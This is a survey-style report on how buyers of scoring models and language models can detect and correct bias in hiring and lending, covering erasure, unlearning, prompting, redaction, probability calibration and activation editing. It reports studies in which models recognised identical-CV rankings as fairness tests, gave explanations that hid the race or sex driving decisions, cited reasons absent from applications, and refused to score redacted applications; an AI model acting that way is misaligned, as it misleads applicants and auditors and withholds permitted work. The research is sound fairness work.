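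Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks, each of which reduces a measure of the representation's statistical dependence on S, including nonlinear dependence. Between rounds, it rearranges the representation to keep the useful information easy to extract. They found that erasure reduced task performance less on representations from more capable language models, which separate S from other information more cleanly.

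*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce a version of x that is independent of S, and a decoder to rebuild x from that version and the person's value of S. If the independence is exact and the decoder rebuilds x perfectly, the encoder has removed only S. The proof of this assumes that everything else in the representation is unrelated to S, which is unlikely for CVs or credit files. Simai and colleagues report that small departures from this assumption did little harm in a simulation, and acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not achieve exact independence and perfect rebuilding.

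If a buyer erases S with an encoder, the vendor's last layer won't work on the new representation. The buyer would have to train another last layer, which requires outcomes. The buyer might avoid this by using the decoder to rebuild every applicant's representation with the same value of S, because the result would be in the format that the vendor's last layer takes as input.

### Adjusting the whole network

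In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) gave the name "intra-processing" to methods that take a finished network and a new dataset and return corrected weights. One intended user is a court that licenses a model without its training data but keeps its own records of reoffending. Their methods search for the weights with the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases), and they give a score of zero to any weights that leave the chosen measure of bias at 0.05 or more.

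The simplest method, random perturbation, multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, finds the best cutoff, and measures the result. After many tries, it keeps the best version. Layer-wise optimisation instead uses the results of earlier tries to choose the next change. This search is slow, so it changes one layer at a time.

Adversarial fine-tuning uses gradient descent, the same method that trained the network. It requires calculating how a tiny change in each weight affects the bias, but a selection rate is a count of decisions, so it doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Savani and colleagues therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the bias in small batches of cases, and use its smooth estimate instead. They also adapt an older training method in which the critic learns to predict S.

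All these methods work without the vendor's data, but they need cases with outcomes and group labels. The corrected model uses the same weights and cutoff for everyone, so the buyer doesn't need to know a new applicant's group unless the model already took it as an input.

On census, bank marketing and COMPAS data, Savani and colleagues report that these methods clearly outperformed three corrections that change only the outputs. The comparison favours their methods, which optimised the score used to judge them, while each output correction is designed for its own fixed measure. Even so, the edits to the network sometimes beat an output correction on the measure it was designed for. The datasets had so few rows that it was hard to keep bias below the limit on new cases. Random perturbation is especially prone to this problem because it selects the best of many random tries on one dataset,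 and that result is partly due to luck.

They also tested three networks that judge whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.52–0.54 |
| Random perturbation | 0.53–0.59 |
| Layer-wise optimisation | 0.51–0.53 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.91–0.92 |

Guessing would score 0.5, and the uncorrected networks scored close to that, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning came from removing bias and how much from learning to recognise smiles. An output correction for equalized odds scored 0.98, but it presumably exceeded the limit on bias, since Savani and colleagues don't treat it as the best method.

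They also trained the same network from ten random starting points and found that bias varied about ten times as much as accuracy did. This finding may be more useful to a buyer, because a vendor could train several versions and let the buyer choose the least biased, with little loss of accuracy. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, argue more generally for choosing this way when many models predict almost equally well.

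### Unlearning with influence functions

Unlearning methods try to undo the effect of particular training examples without retraining. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, run paired queries and take the average change in the prediction as the bias, B. They then use an influence function to estimate how B would change if the vendor had left out a training example z:

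influence of z on B = −∇B × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), shows how the model's loss on z changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the training data, and its inverse turns ∇L(z) into an estimated change in the weights. Multiplying by ∇B, which shows how the bias changes with each weight, gives the estimated change in bias. The examples with the most harmful influence are the ones to unlearn.

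This ranking requires the training data. For buyers without it, Chen, Yang and colleagues use a small outside dataset of pairs. Each pair contains a case c that fits the biased pattern, such as a blond woman, and a counterpart c′ with the same outcome but a different value of S. The update is

new weights = old weights + Σ H⁻¹ × (∇L(c) − ∇L(c′))

The first term undoes some of the model's fit to the biased pattern, and the second improves its fit to the counterparts. In the deep networks, the researchers changed only the last layer.

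| Data and prediction | S | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, income | Sex | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 85.4% | 81.9% |
| Adult census, income | Race | 0.009 | 0.001 | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| Celebrity photos, blond hair | Sex | 0.42 | 0.07 | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| Coloured digits, digit | Colour | 0.49 | 0.20 | 51.3% | 80.0% |

The strongest result was on photos, where accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 47% to 87%. The update took about three minutes, while each method that retrained the network took more than six hours.

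The census results are weaker. Flipping a person's sex changed the original predictions by only 2 percentage points on average, and removing that effect by unlearning lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A buyer with black-box access could reduce the same measure to zero by averaging the outputs of two queries, which lowered accuracy by less than a point in Arévalo and Oliva's tests. In a separate test on the census data, unlearning reduced the effect of flipping sex to 0.002, but a measure of demographic parity was still 0.14, where zero is parity.

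In a simple test of telling coloured 3s from coloured 8s, the outside pairs reduced bias from 0.37 to 0.11, about as well as the training examples, which reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.12. However, the pairs came from the test portion of the same dataset, and a buyer's own cases will usually differ more from the vendor's data.

Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, tried a modified version of the method and got mixed results. On bird photographs, where the model relied on how close the bird was to the camera, the demographic parity gap shrank by 95%. In another test, where they had added a red patch to half the training pictures of birds, unlearning made the gap 35% larger, apparently because the corrected model began to treat the absence of a patch as a clue. They didn't apply the method to photos of celebrities, because they had no easy way to make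 a counterpart of the opposite sex. Chen, Yang and colleagues had instead paired photos of different people who shared many other traits.

The same study shows how unlearning can destroy a model. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do badly on the examples it should forget, shrank the demographic parity gap in smile detection by 97%, but it also cut accuracy from 94% to 51%, about the same as random guessing. It still ranked first on the study's combined measure of fairness, accuracy, privacy and speed.

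Influence functions are also harder to use on large language models. *SIMU* (2025) cites the computation needed to invert H and the accuracy lost to approximations. A related method in *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) removes chosen attributes while the network is still training, so only the vendor could apply it.

### The limit on removing an attribute

If S strongly predicts the outcome, removing S also removes useful information. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, express this as a limit. Write Z for the representation after correction. Mutual information, I, measures how much one variable reveals about another, and conditional entropy, H(Y|S), measures how uncertain the outcome remains once S is known. Then

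I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;S) + H(Y|S)

What the representation reveals about the outcome can't exceed what it reveals about S plus the uncertainty that S leaves. A short proof uses the fact that Z reveals at least as much about Y and S together as about Y alone:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) ≤ I(Z;S) + H(Y|S)

After perfect erasure, I(Z;S) is zero, so Z can carry at most H(Y|S) bits of information about Y. For the lender, whose groups have base rates of 50% and 36%, the outcome has 0.99 bits of uncertainty, or 0.98 once the group is known, so this limit barely restricts prediction. If 95% of one group and 5% of an equally large second group were qualified, the limit would be 0.29 bits out of 1, and no method could erase the group and still predict well. Actual predictions may fall far short of these limits.

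Li and colleagues checked the limit by predicting blond hair from celebrity photos, with sex as S. They varied the number of blond men and non-blond women in the training data, and their estimates always stayed within the limit. When they removed all such people, sex predicted hair colour perfectly, and six methods for removing bias during training lowered the information about sex by at most 3.5%. On photos of blond men and non-blond women, those methods were right 29% to 34% of the time, no better than an ordinary network's 34%. As the link between S and the outcome grew stronger, every method eventually stopped outperforming the ordinary network.

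A buyer should calculate H(Y|S) on its own cases, because a strong link between Y and S in the vendor's data may be an accident of sampling. If it is, the buyer's ceiling is higher. But the network may never have learned to tell hair colour from sex, and then the buyer has to train more of the network on new examples.

### What the weights leave unknown

With the weights, a buyer can learn almost anything about how the model turns inputs into scores. Paired queries test only the cases the buyer sends, but an optimisation solver with access to the weights can search all possible inputs for the one where changing S changes the score most. If the solver proves that no change exceeds a limit, that proof serves as a certificate. Vidal and Ferry survey such methods and warn that they remain hard to scale to large models.

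The weights reveal much less about the people in the training data. They might show that living in a certain district lowers an applicant's score by 0.1, but not whether this is because borrowers there defaulted more often or because the vendor's records were wrong. They don't show how many older women the vendor had data on, so the buyer can't tell which scores are based on only a few cases. The buyer also can't tell whether its own reference cases were in the training data, which would make them unfit for measuring bias.

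The weights file also doesn't identify which numbers in the representation reveal race, so the buyer still needs cases labelled by race to find them. A vendor that won't release its training data may agree to supply counts by group and outcome, the source of the outcome records, and the dates they cover. These would answer some of the buyer's questions about the data without exposing any individual's records.

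## Language models used to judge people

A buyer can use a general-purpose language model instead of a purpose-built scoring model. The buyer sends the model a job description, an applicant's CV and written instructions, and the model returns a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Most buyers reach the model through an API, a connection to the vendor's computers that gives black-box access and sometimes the probabilities behind an answer.

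The buyer of a language model has two options that the buyer of a credit score lacks. It can tell the model not to discriminate, and it can delete names and other clues to protected characteristics from the CV. If the API returns probabilities, the buyer can fit a statistical correction to them. With an open-weight model, it can also edit the calculation inside the model.

### Which way the bias runs

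Most audits of language models use paired queries in which only the name on the CV changes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked each of 14 models whether to call candidates for a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of black- and white-sounding names. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The bias between men and women reversed in the same way, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

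The direction of the bias also depends on the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) to estimate salaries, and all five gave figures 1% to 2.8% higher for men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo found that models from the Llama 2 and GPT-4 period were more likely to hire women, but that most of them offered women less pay. The wording of the job advert matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that "agentic" adverts, which stress qualities such as drive and independence, lowered women's scores across six open-weight models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. A buyer therefore can't rely on published results to learn which group its model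 favours, and has to test the model on its own task.

Newer models show little bias in simple tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

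Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B on CVs for jobs in India. Surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference overall. But GPT-OSS-120B scored the same CV 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out this example after seeing the results, and other differences went the opposite way, so it isn't evidence of caste bias. Such a gap would still be unfair to the lower-scoring applicant. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models released in autumn 2026.

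The order of the CVs can matter more than the names. When Roy, Majumdar and Deb showed four models two CVs, each model picked the stronger CV much more often when it came second. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, the first one listed had an advantage about as large as any demographic effect they measured. A buyer can avoid this problem by having the model score each applicant separately.

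Rankings also make a poor test of bias if the applications are identical except for the names. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under different names, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually described it as a fairness test. They also tied every set of copies that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so a tie doesn't show how a model treats race. To disguise the test, the researchers used applications of varying quality and rotated the names so that each group had equally strong applications. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

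### Telling the model not to discriminate

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, but bias that is absent with a short prompt can appear with a longer one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave the CVs of IT workers to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. In simple prompts, these instructions nearly eliminated the gaps.

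The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the three commercial models favoured black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured black and female candidates.

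Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but it was about as large after they deleted that language. A buyer therefore has to test the exact prompt it will use and retest it after every edit. It is unclear whether newer models still have this weakness, because Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained no such details.

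Telling models to disregard name and gender also made little difference in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues ran Japanese-format CVs through Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, using 43,200 calls in total. Without the instruction, the models scored a CV an average of 0.16 points higher under a woman's name on a scale of 1 to 10, equivalent to one extra point for about one woman in six. The instruction reduced the gap to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A modest benefit remains possible, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 40% and the study tried only one wording.

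In mortgage lending, instructions sometimes made the bias worse. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) presented each of 8,373 real applications to language models twice, with the same finances but different neighbourhood figures. One version used figures for the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other used figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. It refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood.

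The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, under three prompts:

| Model | No instruction | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "You are a fair lending examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A general reminder of fair lending law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The gap for Mistral-7B, the fourth model, stayed near zero under every prompt. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that an explicit instruction may draw a model's attention to the neighbourhood without stopping the model from using it.

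These are small models, and a lender would probably use a larger one. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers used a different chat format from the one the models were trained on, which could have made the instructions in particular less effective.

### Reasons that leave out the bias

Buyers cannot reliably detect bias by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and described her skills from government work as transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, whose CV was the same, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

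Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking models to give reasons for their decisions made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate and did not consistently reduce bias.

A model can also refuse two groups at similar rates but give them different reasons. In the mortgage audit, Mistral-7B refused applications from both kinds of neighbourhood at almost the same rate. But among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 2.6 when it was white. It cited "other" in 51% of the Hispanic versions and 8% of the white ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and "other" leaves the applicant with nothing to fix or dispute.

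Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The prompt contained no credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, listed it as a reason in 53% of refusals for black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 46% of refusals for the matched white ones.

Anti-bias instructions made the models' use of vague reasons more unequal between groups. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons in 60 combinations of model, state and group. Without an instruction, the models cited "other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 combinations. With the reminder of fair lending law, they did so in 35. A lender that uses a language model should therefore compare reasons between groups as well as decisions. It should also check every reason against the applicant's file before putting it in a refusal letter.

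### When removing names is enough

Redaction means deleting identifying details before the model reads the application. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a filter that replaced each name with a placeholder, and the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was bound to happen because the two CVs in each pair differed only in the name, so the filter made the prompts identical. The test shows that the filter found every name, but not that the models would treat the CVs of real men and women alike, since these also differ in other ways.

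GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the applications the filter had redacted, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety rules. A buyer should count refusals during its trial, and could try replacing the placeholder with a plain candidate number. It could also score each application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and average the two scores. This is the marginal average again, and like redaction it leaves every other clue in place.

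Redaction is enough if the remaining text doesn't reveal the person's group, or if the remaining clues don't affect the model's output. Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding a line about a college alumni network to CVs without names. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Race seems to be the main explanation, because the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers edited information about race out of the models, though the colleges may also differ in prestige.

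Keita and colleagues measured how much of the gap in estimated salary between men and women redaction might leave. Their CVs signalled sex through a header with the name, title and pronouns, and through descriptions such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. The researchers varied the header and the descriptions separately on 300 CVs. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so deleting the header would have left at least two-fifths of the gap. A language model had written the descriptions to fit stereotypes, and real CVs probably fit them less consistently.

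In the mortgage audit, by contrast, deleting one field, the neighbourhood's minority share, might have removed most of the bias, because the two versions of each application differed only in that field and, slightly, in the neighbourhood's relative income. A lender has no good reason to give the model the minority share, though a full address could still reveal some of the same information.

To find out whether redaction is enough, a buyer can test for proxies as it would in training data, by checking whether a classifier can predict sex or race from the redacted applications of people who volunteered that information. If it can, the buyer can add the likely clues to identical CVs one at a time and see which ones change the score. The buyer can't just delete every clue, because some, such as a degree or a second language, may be real qualifications.

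### Correcting the model's probabilities

When clues have to stay in, the buyer can correct the model's outputs instead, but this requires outputs more detailed than a yes or no. When Roy, Majumdar and Deb removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 60, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. The buyer also has to calibrate the scores for each model, because the same score can mean different things. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

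Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, use the probabilities behind a model's answers. A language model generates text by giving every possible next word or symbol a probability. If the question is multiple-choice, the probabilities of the letters A and B show how strongly the model leans towards each answer. Suppose a lender wants equalized odds and doesn't know new applicants' groups. The method works like this:

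1. Ask the model whether the applicant will repay, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Ask which group the applicant belongs to, assuming that they will repay. Then ask again, assuming that they will default.
3. Multiply the answers to get the probability of each combination of group and outcome.
4. Do this for every case in a labelled reference set, and use logistic regression to calibrate the probabilities against the true groups and outcomes.
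5. Fit a small fair classifier that takes the calibrated probabilities as its only inputs.

Step 3 uses the rule

P(group, outcome | x) = P(outcome | x) × P(group | outcome, x)

Suppose the model estimates that an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. It also estimates a 20% chance that the applicant belongs to group B if they repay, and a 40% chance if they default.

| | Repays | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
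| Group A | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Group B | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

The most accurate rule that doesn't use group labels requires these four numbers. Step 4 is necessary because the model's raw probabilities reflect its training text, not the lender's applicants, and can change with the wording of the question. For each new applicant, the lender asks the same three questions and passes the calibrated answers to the classifier. The lender is then guessing the applicant's group, which raises the legal and ethical problems described earlier.

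Xian and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on five datasets, including census incomes, COMPAS and short biographies. They combined it with three established fairness algorithms, and the resulting predictions generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than the uncorrected ones.

The method's main advantage is that it needs little data. On the Adult census data, with fewer than about 1,000 labelled cases, the four probabilities worked better than the original 97 columns or the thousands of numbers in the models' internal representations. Four numbers can't hold everything a classifier could learn from a large reference set, so the original columns worked better than the probabilities when there were more cases, and the internal representations worked best when there were many more.

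In most tests, leaving out the questions about the group made the results worse. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the models were poor at predicting race from the other inputs. Even after calibration, a classifier using their answers identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Some APIs return probabilities for only the most likely answers, and others return none. GPT-4o's API returned the top 20, so Xian and colleagues assigned a probability close to zero to any answer missing from the list. For APIs that return no probabilities, they mention that the buyer can ask the same question many times with the model's randomness switched on and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence. Their experiments don't cover either method.

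Repeating a question gives an imprecise estimate of the probability of an answer. If the true probability is 0.7, asking 20 times gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.2. Asking 100 times reduces the margin to ±0.09, but three questions would then require 300 calls per applicant. Asking the model for its confidence takes far fewer calls, though the buyer would still have to calibrate the answers.

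### Editing race and sex out of the calculation

With an open-weight model, the buyer can instead change how the model processes the application. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Karvonen and Marks use affine concept editing, a form of linear erasure that replaces the part of each activation linked to race or sex with a neutral value.

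They first run the model on invented decision scenarios that mention people from two groups, such as black and white candidates. At each layer, they calculate the average activation for each group, r₊ and r₋, and the direction in which the two differ:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of each number in the activation, which keeps numbers that vary a lot from dominating. Dividing d by its length gives a direction u of length 1. The neutral value is halfway between the two groups along that direction:

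b = ½ × (r₊·u + r₋·u)

When the model reads a real CV, the edit changes every activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the groups average 3 and 1 along u, so b is 2. If v is (5, 5), then v·u is 7, and the edit subtracts (7 − 2) × u, or (3, 4), to give (2, 1). After the edit, every activation has a value of 2 along u. The researchers make one such edit for race and another for sex, at every token and every layer.

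Setting the value to zero instead of b is simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The buyer doesn't need applicants' group labels to fit or use the edit, because the directions come from the invented scenarios.

In the realistic tests, the edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue was a college, although the researchers had fitted it on scenarios that didn't use colleges as a clue. To check for side effects, they gave the models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and compared acceptance rates in the realistic hiring tests:

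| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general ability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B. The change in acceptance rates could matter more to an employer. Karvonen and Marks attribute it mainly to the removal of bias, but that probably doesn't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's would raise the average by only 6 points, but the model's rate rose by 13.5. A buyer that uses this edit should expect to adjust its cutoff or instructions afterwards and check that the model still prefers better-qualified candidates.

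The tests covered only four open-weight models, each with at most 27 billion weights, and measured only differences between black and white candidates and between men and women. An employer worried about age or disability would need to find and test new directions. A customer of a closed model can't make the edit, though the model's vendor could.

### Language models against conventional ones

If the buyer's data are already in a table, it may not need a language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight conventional methods for reducing bias with eight ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini. Most of the prompts included 16 past cases as examples, chosen or relabelled to make the predictions fairer. The conventional models trained on all the past cases. The table shows averages for each set of eight methods:

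| Data and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, prompting | Gap in selection rates, conventional | Gap in selection rates, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, sex | 83% | 79% | 11 points | 15 points |
| COMPAS, sex | 64% | 61% | 13 points | 13 points |
| COMPAS, race | 64% | 59% | 12 points | 39 points |
| Credit card default, sex | 81% | 67% | 1 point | 4 points |

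The language model did especially poorly on the credit dataset. Prompting it was less accurate than predicting that no customer would default, which would have been right for about 78% of them.

The researchers repeated the Adult tests with stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking), and the conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons of accuracy and fairness. Fine-tuning a language model on all the training data helped but did not make it significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

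Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting. Li, Zhang and colleagues trace much of the difference to balanced test sets, which have equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When they switched from a balanced set to a random sample of the same data, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor's fairness figures come from a balanced test set.

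These results fit those of Xian and colleagues, who found that a language model's probabilities were most useful when there were few labelled cases. A lender with thousands of past loans in a table would probably do better with a conventional model. A language model makes more sense for an employer with only free-text CVs and a few hundred recorded outcomes.

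## Choosing a method and checking that it worked

In the largest test comparing the two approaches, adjusting a model's outputs, which is all some buyers can do, worked no worse than having the vendor build fairness into training. But the test was run under conditions that many buyers don't meet.

### What a buyer loses by working only on outputs

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, five from the US census bureau's household survey and one on the use of medical services. Some were ordinary models, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Others used one of five popular methods that reduce gaps between groups by changing the data or the training. For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt took the model with the most accurate scores and set separate cutoffs for each racial group to keep the gap in error rates within a chosen limit. They repeated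 this for a range of limits. At every limit, the model with adjusted cutoffs matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

Many earlier papers reported that training methods did better than cutoffs. Cruz and Hardt blame two mistakes. The papers often compared cutoffs that closed the gap between groups completely with training methods that left part of it open, and often compared methods that started from models of different quality.

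Cruz and Hardt correct for the difference in quality with a step they call unprocessing. Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a 20-point gap, and a model trained for fairness is 77% accurate with a 5-point gap, so neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing means choosing the group cutoffs that make the second model as accurate as possible, however large its gap becomes. If its accuracy rises only to 79%, its scores are slightly worse than the first model's. The first model, with cutoffs set for a 5-point gap, should then be at least 77% accurate. Real pairs of models in the study followed this pattern.

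Smaller studies mostly agree. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) reports very similar results from group cutoffs and from a training constraint. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used artificial data generated to protect privacy, and found that training constraints reduced bias less than corrections to the data or the outputs, but largely preserved accuracy. Combining a training method with an output correction rarely helps. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the combination usually gave a result between those of the two methods used alone.

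### When the result may not carry over

Cruz and Hardt could choose the best of 1,000 models for each dataset, while a buyer has to start from the model it bought. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. In their original theory, Hardt and colleagues guarantee good results from cutoffs only if the scores are close to the best possible prediction.

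*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly an output correction can do when the buyer sees only a model's yes-or-no decisions. In an example adapted from the paper, half of all applicants repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 95% of people, and a credit check alone does so for 90%. Even with both pieces of information, the most accurate yes-or-no model accepts everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. The buyer can learn only an applicant's group from these decisions, so it can equalize error rates only by treating everyone alike, which makes it right 50% of the time. A rule based on the credit check would have equal error rates and be right 90% of the time.

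This buyer could solve the problem with scores from a model that estimated probabilities from both inputs. The favoured group would score 0.99 or 0.68, depending on the credit check, and the other group 0.32 or 0.01. With a cutoff of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other, the buyer would accept exactly the people who passed the check. But if the vendor had limited its model to a single input, as in Woodworth and colleagues' second example, the scores would indicate only a person's group, and the buyer would need a different model.

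Groups and outcomes are rarely linked this closely, and Cruz and Hardt found no such case in their data. To look for a milder version of the problem, a buyer can use its reference set to fit a simple model that predicts the outcome from the purchased score, the permitted inputs and the group label. If this model is clearly more accurate on held-out cases than one using only the score and group label, the vendor's score leaves out useful information that no choice of cutoffs can restore. Trying several permitted gaps is also worthwhile, because *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) proves that cutoffs on an imperfect score can behave inconsistently as the permitted gap changes.

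The group cutoffs also required knowing each person's race at decision time. Many training methods need group labels only during training, so the study doesn't show which approach is better for a buyer that can't use them when making decisions. In the earlier example, the lender earned less when it guessed people's groups from their districts than when it used the labels.

Sample size matters too. For each census dataset, Cruz and Hardt chose cutoffs using data on roughly 120,000 people or more. On the medical data they had about 10,000, and the results were much less certain. They did not test text or images, so the study offers little evidence about language models that read CVs.

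### Four questions in order

A buyer can narrow the choice of method by answering these questions in order:

1. What should the correction achieve? The buyer may want to stop using the sensitive attribute (S), stop inferring it from proxies, or equalize results. If it wants equal results, it has to choose between selection rates and error rates.
2. What access does the vendor give? The buyer should find out whether it gets scores, whether it can choose the inputs, and whether S is one of them.
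3. Can the buyer lawfully use each applicant's group label in the decision?
4. Is the reference set large enough to show whether the correction worked? As a reminder, a 5-point gap in selection rates takes about 2,600 people per group, and error rates usually take several times more.

| Aim | Access and labels | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using S, or stop inferring it | The model takes S as an input, and the buyer can choose inputs | Average the scores from paired queries, with the same weights for everyone |
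| Stop using S | The model takes S, but the buyer has only a file of past cases and scores | towerDebias, which leaves the proxy effect in place |
| Stop inferring S | The model never took S, and the buyer has outcomes and labels | Fit a new model with S and average its predictions over S |
| Equal results | Scores, and labels the buyer can use in decisions | Group cutoffs with a small permitted gap |
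| Equal results | Scores, and labels the buyer can use only for fitting | A correction based on the score and permitted inputs |
| Equal results | Decisions only, and labels the buyer can use | Ask for scores; failing that, flip some decisions at random by group |
| Fewer errors for people the model serves badly | Scores and outcomes, with or without labels | Multiaccuracy boosting |

A buyer with too few labelled cases can still average the model's outputs across paired queries, but can't show how this changed the gap between groups. The other corrections should wait until the reference set is large enough to test them.

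A buyer with good training data can also test a replacement model. Access to the weights helps most with an open-weight language model, because the buyer can edit race and sex out of its calculations when redacting names isn't enough.

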